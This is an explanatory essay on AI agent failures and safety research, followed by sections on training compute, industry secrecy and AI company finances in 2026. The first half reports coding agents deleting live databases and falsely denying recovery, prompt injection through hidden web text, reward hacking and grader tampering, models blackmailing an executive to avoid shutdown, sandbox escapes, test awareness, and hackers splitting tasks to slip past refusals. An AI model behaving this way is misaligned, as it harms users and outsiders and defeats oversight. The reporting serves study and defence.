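In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a "code and action freeze", so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, notes that Lemkin tried anyway and recovered everything. If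 he had believed the agent, its false statement would have made the loss permanent.

Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the company's cloud provider. The same call also wiped the backups stored with the database, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, and the outage lasted about 30 hours. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but that some of its customers could hardly do business in the meantime.

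Both agents produced something like a confession when their users asked what had happened. Replit's agent called the deletion "a catastrophic error in judgment", according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Such replies are weak evidence about the cause, because the model writes a plausible explanation based on the history available to it, which does not record the calculation that produced the command.

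Lemkin's freeze was only text in the agent's history, so it made a deletion less likely but not impossible. If an agent ignores such an instruction once in 10,000 actions, a company whose agents take 1,000 actions a day should expect a violation about every ten days. A password that does not allow deletions blocks every attempt. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and Replit began to separate the database its agent works on from the live one. PocketOS would also have needed backups that its agent could not reach.

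### Instructions hidden in a hotel's web page

Outsiders can cause other failures by planting instructions in text that an agent reads. Suppose an agent is comparing hotels in Lisbon, and one hotel's page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI assistants to forward the user's recent emails to a certain address. The user sees nothing unusual, but the agent's software adds the page to the history, and the model may treat the hidden instruction as part of its task. This attack is called *prompt injection*, and it doesn't require access to the user's computer.

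Ordinary software can avoid a similar problem. A well-written database program receives a command and a customer's name separately, so it never runs the name as a command. A language model receives the user's request and the hotel's page as one sequence of tokens. Markers show where each begins, but the markers are tokens too, and the same attention calculation combines information from all of them. The page has to influence the model's next step, or the agent could not compare hotels. Training can teach the model to use the price on a page and ignore an order on it, but the model learns this from examples, so it usually ignores such orders but is not guaranteed to. Some orders in documents are also legitimate, such as the steps in a manual that a user asks an agent to follow.

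Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports results on a test by the security company Gray Swan, in which a single attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. When the attacker made ten attempts, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with 100 attempts the figure was 63%. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those last two figures would be 38% and 99%, so nearly all attacks evidently failed in some of the test's situations. Still, an attacker can put different versions of a text on thousands of pages and needs only a few agents to follow the instructions in it.

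Newer models resist prompt injection better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of successful attacks yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model compared.

Many developers add a filter that looks for injected instructions. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had been reported to stop almost all attacks. When the team adapted its attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A filter's success against past attacks may therefore be little evidence that it will stop future ones.

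A more robust approach limits what an agent can do after it has read something untrustworthy. In CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the web pages but cannot call any tools. The surrounding software tracks the source of each piece of information, so it can refuse to send emails to an address that came from a hotel's page. An agent completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test with CaMeL, compared with 84% without it. The design works better for tasks that an agent can plan in advance, such as booking from a known site, than for tasks where each step depends on what the last page contained. The programmer Simon Willison recommends the simpler precaution of never combining private data, untrusted text and a way to send information out in one agent, since an attacker needs all three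 to steal data.

### From a burning boat to a broken promise

An agent can also do harm by pursuing its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described a system trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing it. The system found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, repeatedly crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

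This is *reward hacking*. Like clicks on YouTube, the points were only a stand-in for what the designers wanted. Coding agents have many opportunities for reward hacking. In the online shop with the faulty discount, for example, an agent could make all twelve tests pass by correcting the formula or by editing the failing test to accept 99.9 as the right price. METR found in June 2025 that o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on one set of research tasks, in some cases by tampering with the code that timed or scored its work.

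AI agents sometimes put considerable effort into cheating on tests. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reported that the model had recognised a benchmark for finding obscure information on the web and decrypted its answers. Four months later some of OpenAI's models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on an evaluation (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026). The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026), they were running with weaker safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their hacking skills. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented"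 and later said that it could have reacted sooner.

When a grader (the software that scores a model's answers) is accurate, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned to do the task or to satisfy the grader, because both produce the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish them. They took versions of o3 from several stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training, then made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The team then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

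| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The team put the claims in training documents because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise them as part of a test. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably explains why both early copies broke the promise less often than before the fine-tuning.

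On coding tasks, the later versions also sided increasingly with the grader on trivial matters, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. In one transcript the team selected, a user asked for an odd number, but the model found data showing that the grader rewarded even numbers and gave an even one. These versions of o3 were never released, so the percentages do not describe a public product. The trend matters more than the exact percentages. Guessing what the grader rewards works in almost any training environment, so Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more of this guessing.

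### Blackmail at a fictional company

A model may also choose a harmful action that nobody rewarded. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which implied that the company would soon replace the model with another AI system and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair, according to the model's documentation, which Willison quotes in *Agentic Misalignment*.

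Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from several companies, VentureBeat reported. In one test, the model managed a firm's email and learned from the messages that an executive was having a secret affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other versions, models passed on confidential military designs. In one extreme version, many models cancelled an emergency alert that could have saved the executive's life. Explicit instructions not to endanger people or exploit personal information reduced blackmail but did not end it, with one model's rate falling from 96% to 37%.

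Critics objected that the scenario was contrived because the emails contained hardly anything except the threat and the means of stopping it. A model trained on millions of stories might simply have treated the scenario as another story and continued it. Anthropic partly agreed. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had deliberately limited the models' choices and said the models would normally refuse harmful requests. But Anthropic replied that models from different developers had behaved so similarly that one company's training could not be the cause, and that such tests are meant to find a weakness before agents have this much access in real firms.

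The tests show that the safety training of 2025 could fail completely in a situation it had not covered, though critics are right that 96% is not an estimate of how often an office agent would blackmail anyone. Whether a model is "only" continuing a story matters less than it might seem, because the email software would send the threat either way.

### When the simulation was real

Part of this objection does not apply to evidence from 2026, because nobody designed the situations to tempt a model into harming outsiders. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four hacking exercises in which an outside firm had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, Claude did have internet access, and it broke into the systems of real organisations.

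In one of these cases, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious and let the model continue. The model wrote that real harm was now more likely, but attacked anyway. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned but narrow, because the models only tried to solve the exercise. The company searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The search does not show how often models attack when they have the opportunity, because in most of those transcripts the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

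The UK AI Security Institute saw problems more often. It gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as it normally did then. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In both sets of tests, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, so ordinary users would have been much less likely to see this behaviour.

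Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did much better in November 2026. Help Net Security reported on a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the *sandbox*, the closed environment in which a model works. Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the model's risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour as low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary often critical of the company, tentatively agreed.

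### A model that suspects a test

The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 had considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which makes the fall from 39% to 3.1% less reassuring.

Suppose a model misbehaves 10% of the time in real use and in tests it doesn't recognise, but only 1% of the time in tests it does recognise. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%, less than a fifth of the real rate. If the next model recognises every test, the measured rate will fall to 1% even if it misbehaves just as often in real use.

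Something similar happened in the blackmail tests. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was probably a test. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tried a more direct experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards. The task contained an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark that measures behaviour. The same sentence had made little difference to its predecessor, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one unusual task, and peralice calls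 the results very tentative. They also contain good news, since Fable 5.2 cheated less than its predecessor with or without the added sentence.

Researchers can look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested inside the network as well as in its writing. In 43% of the transcripts from one of Anthropic's audits, the internal signals suggested that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic published these numbers with little or no estimate of how the suspicion changed the model's behaviour. The objection seems fair because the direction of the effect is not obvious. A model that suspects an ethics test may behave better than usual, but in the hacking exercises, the belief that everything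 was simulated gave Claude a reason to go ahead.

### Spies with a coding agent

People can also use agents to do harm on purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped a group of hackers who were using Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers got into a few of them. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but China denied this.

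According to Anthropic, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers got past Claude's training by dividing the work into innocent-looking tasks and claiming to be a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes hallucinated, reporting passwords that did not work or "secrets" that were already public, and the hackers lost time checking its results. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for others to confirm the account. If the company's estimate is roughly right, a few people could attack many organisations at once, which had previously required a large team.

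By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 others had warned in an open letter that hospitals, water plants and other organisations had only months to prepare for far more attacks that use AI (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some of the signatories sell AI and security services, so they could gain from the alarm. Defenders can also use the same models to find weaknesses and repair them, and whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends largely on how fast defenders act.

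### Weaknesses in the cryptography of the internet

Some security weaknesses take years to repair. Secure websites, messages and payments rely on mathematical problems that are easy to set but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product is impractical if they are large enough. Nobody has proved that such problems have no shortcut, but cryptographers trust them because experts have searched for one for decades without success.

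AI models are now also used to search for weaknesses in cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. The other worked on a version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, that had fewer rounds of scrambling than the full cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

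A more serious announcement came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's *post-quantum* standards, newer methods that use different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

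Outsiders cannot yet judge how bad the weaknesses are, but governments have taken them seriously. Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same move. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery was valid and involved algorithms now in use. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

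One could argue that the companies should not have looked for these flaws. They answer that the flaws have always been there and other laboratories will find them too, so it is better for defenders to know first. This argument is convincing as long as defenders are first and the methods stay secret. It is weaker for messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, because switching to better cryptography later does not protect them.

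### Teaching a model why

*Alignment training* is further training meant to make a model act as its developers intend. To prevent blackmail, developers can train a model on blackmail scenarios and reward it for refusing. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that training older Claude models on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved their scores on that test, but not their behaviour in separate audits.

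Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas worked better. Its misbehaviour on the same test fell to about zero, even though the advice had little in common with the test's situations. It also helped to train on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should act and why. These results may mean that explanations carry over to new situations better than a list of right answers does. However, the results come from older models, and a more capable model might have recognised the test.

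Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the models, was less optimistic in December 2026. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Højmark and colleagues suggest this may be hard to fix because, if a model has learned to seek its grader's approval, punishing it for bad behaviour may teach it only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. More varied training would not reveal the problem either, because such a model earns the same reward as an honest one whenever it correctly guesses what the grader will approve.

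Developers therefore also monitor what their agents do, although METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents in October 2026.

### Company thresholds and a six-week delay

The EU's AI Act sets some duties for developers, but the companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is too dangerous to release. Their *safety frameworks* are written policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and state which safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and limited the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The same month, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of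 the hacking incidents, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

These decisions leave much to judgement. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though he thinks most of the results are good. He disputes its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not reached a threshold for speeding up AI research, citing METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic. Outside reviewers also depend on the company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own report, and the company could have vetoed or redacted it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

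A company can also rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. In a statement on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety cited this change, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including Max Tegmark, who has long called for a pause, and some who want AI to develop faster.

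On 30 November Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also hold back general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse, and would try waiting 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable models.

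Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is far less than six weeks, perhaps because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and no other company has to wait. The extra time may still be useful if Anthropic uses it to fix known weaknesses in its security, which it can do regardless of its competitors' actions.

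## Money, computing power and the move from universities to companies

The University of Toronto group trained AlexNet on two graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. The largest training runs now cost far more than a university can afford. This rise in cost has changed who builds the leading models and how much they publish.

### A billion times the compute in 13 years

Epoch AI estimates how many operations developers used to train well-known models.

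| Model | Date | Training compute (operations) | Average yearly growth since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | – |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.8 times |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 times |

Training compute grew by a factor of 1.06 billion in the 12.8 years between AlexNet and Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. On average, it multiplied by about 5.1 each year, doubling roughly every five months. The two graphics cards that trained AlexNet would have needed about 16 million years to train Grok 4.

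All three were among the largest models of their time. Epoch AI estimates slightly slower growth for notable models of every size since 2010, at 4.4 to 4.7 times a year. The leading models of late 2026 probably took more compute to train than Grok 4, but their developers rarely publish figures.

Epoch AI attributes most of the growth to higher spending and some to better hardware. Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If compute grew by a factor of 4.4 a year over the same period, each dollar bought about 1.8 times as much computation as a year earlier. For GPT-4 and Google's first Gemini models, chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars.

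Such growth will be hard to sustain. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has multiplied by 3.3 each year since 2022. If the largest training runs keep growing faster than that, they will take up a growing share of the world's chips unless developers run them for longer.

### From Toronto to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

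In 2012 AlexNet's three creators founded a company, DNNresearch, that had no products and no other staff. Google bought it in March 2013, reportedly for $44 million, after an auction in which Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind also bid. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

One of the three, Ilya Sutskever, left Google in 2015 to help found OpenAI with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others. OpenAI started as a non-profit lab with $1 billion in pledges, so that its research would not have to earn a return. By 2019 its leaders had decided that donations would never pay for the compute they expected to need. They set up a for-profit arm, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in it that July. In 2021 former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, which they wanted to focus more on safety. They included Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Tom Brown, the first author of the GPT-3 study.

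Work on the leading models moved from universities to companies, along with the researchers. Epoch AI has compute estimates for 18 notable models from 2010 to 2012. Universities and research institutes trained 16 of them, and Google trained the other two. Stanford HAI reports that companies produced 87 of 95 notable models in 2025, universities produced one, and companies and universities produced five together. OpenAI accounted for 19, Google for 12 and Alibaba for 11.

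These counts understate how much universities now contribute. Epoch AI chooses notable models partly because they set records, and setting records increasingly requires expensive training. A university team that discovers a better training method may never appear on the list, even if every company adopts it. But a team that cannot train a large model cannot check whether its method works at that size.

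### What companies stopped publishing

Krizhevsky and colleagues described AlexNet in enough detail for others to rebuild it, and Krizhevsky released code for training such networks. Anyone could obtain the ImageNet photographs. This openness helps explain why nearly every team in the contest switched to the method within two years.

In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and the weights of a small version, but for the first time it withheld a full model, because people might use it to mass-produce spam or false news. Some researchers objected that this drew attention to the danger while preventing outsiders from studying it. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. With GPT-3, it published the number of parameters and the sources of the training text, but customers could use the model only through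 OpenAI's servers.

The GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the model's size, its training data, the hardware and the amount of compute. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons. These are hard to separate, because the same details would help both a rival and someone who wanted to misuse the technology. Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI's earlier openness had been a mistake.

Other companies have since become just as secretive. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, and only four with code that anyone could freely use. Google and Anthropic, like OpenAI, no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40, according to a commentary from Fudan University.

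The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu AI published the weights of strong models in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that each model took less than 1% of the computing power used to train Grok 4. In 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese, and they trail the leading closed models by some months. A company that is behind loses less by publishing its weights, since most customers would otherwise pay the leader. It may also benefit if outside programmers build products on its model. This may also explain why Amazon, whose models have trailed the leaders, announced an open-weight model called Ergo on 1 December, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026).

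Open-weight models are still less open than AlexNet was, because without the training data outsiders cannot repeat the training or check what the models learned from.

### Who pays in 2026

Stanford HAI attributes the growth in computing capacity to the data centres the largest cloud companies are building and to steady demand for training and running leading models. Even Google is seeking outside money for its AI expansion. In June it announced plans to raise $80 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

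Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it sold shares to the public in November, which gives an unusually clear view of an AI developer's finances. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports these figures:

| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | about 144% | about 47% |
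| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |

Quarterly revenue had been $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity it had rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under its long contracts. Another $2 billion of the expenses came from a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. The net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge for the increased value of the company's notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

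Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that $447.5 billion of this is due by the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in only $68 billion a year. It can cover the difference for a while. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and then raised another $81.3 billion in the largest initial share sale in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In the long run, though, it can pay these bills only if its revenue keeps growing quickly, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all".

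### The autumn fall in AI shares

On 22 October the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, had its steepest daily fall since early June, after company results revived fears about the cost of the AI race (CNA's *S&P 500, Nasdaq end sharply lower* (2026)). On 5 November it fell another 5.5%, to 24,315, 11.9% below its October record. The chip company Nvidia lost 9.3% that day and its rival AMD 17.3%. AP's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) also attributes the sell-off to expensive borrowing and to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections, which made it more likely that governments would pause data centre construction.

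Anthropic's shares went on sale at $83 on 19 November and briefly reached $114.99. Five days later they closed at $81.91, according to Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026).

After a partial recovery, the Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187. Investors had learned that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's target (Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026)). Nvidia fell 7.8%, but it was also expected to file a quarterly report late, and senators had questioned its chief executive about chips that may have been illegally diverted.

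### Does the spending follow demand?

People who think the spending is justified can point to Anthropic's revenue, which grew twelvefold in a year, and to the price of short-term computing. If companies had built too many data centres, the owners would be renting out spare capacity cheaply, but Anthropic pays extra for capacity it needs immediately. The company was also profitable in both quarters, excluding share-based pay and the donations.

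The argument that AI is a bubble depends less on today's demand than on how much future growth investors have already paid for. PitchBook (2026), an investment-research firm, calculated that Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Revenue is now $68 billion, so it would have to grow by about 50% to 60% a year for four years. It has grown by nearly that much in a single quarter, so the target isn't absurd. But growth has slowed sharply, and the November share sale valued the company at about 50% more than the earlier valuation. Price cuts and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, and free open-weight models could force prices down further.

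Both sides could be right. In the late 1990s telecoms companies correctly expected internet traffic to grow enormously, but they laid cables faster than customers arrived, and many went bankrupt. The cables remained useful for decades. AI chips lose their value much sooner because newer ones do the same work more cheaply, so if demand arrives even three or four years late, it could ruin a company that borrowed to buy them.

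The evidence of late 2026 therefore suggests that demand is probably real, but it is little help in predicting whether demand will grow fast enough. Share prices don't settle this either, because higher interest rates reduce the value of profits expected far in the future. AI shares could have fallen for that reason even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

### Did money cause the progress or follow it?

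In the early years, large investments mostly came after research successes. AlexNet cost very little to train, and companies bid to hire its creators in an auction after they had won the ImageNet contest. Training the transformer in 2017 took only about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet. Google paid the transformer's inventors, but a well-equipped university could have run the experiment.

Money became much more important after that. GPT-3 had a broadly similar design to GPT-1, which OpenAI had trained two years earlier, but it took about 17,000 times as much compute to train. It could do tasks that smaller models could not. Scaling laws had given OpenAI reason to expect this before it paid for the training.

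A rough calculation suggests that compute accounts for about three-quarters of the progress in pretraining, and better text and methods for the rest. Patel and Han's experiments imply that better text and methods together made training about 44 times as efficient between 2019 and 2025. From GPT-2 to Grok 4, compute grew about 260,000 times. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a similar percentage, so the two gains are best compared in tenfold steps, with 1.6 from better text and methods and 5.4 from compute. The calculation probably understates the contribution of better methods, because Patel and Han tested only small models and some methods help large models more. It also leaves out most of what reinforcement learning added.

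The main counterevidence is that some cheap models have performed about as well as expensive ones on certain benchmarks. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, did about as well as Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, because its training data was carefully selected. DeepSeek-R1 came close to o1 on mathematics with a small fraction of Grok 4's compute. But both were released after more expensive models had shown what was possible, and matching an existing result is usually cheaper than achieving it first.

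If money is the main cause of progress, a long fall in investment should slow improvement in the leading models, probably after a year or two because companies have already ordered many of the chips. The companies with the most compute should also keep their lead. If better ideas are the main cause, progress should continue through a financial crash, and cheaper models should catch up sooner and sometimes take the lead. The falls of autumn 2026 are too recent to test these predictions.
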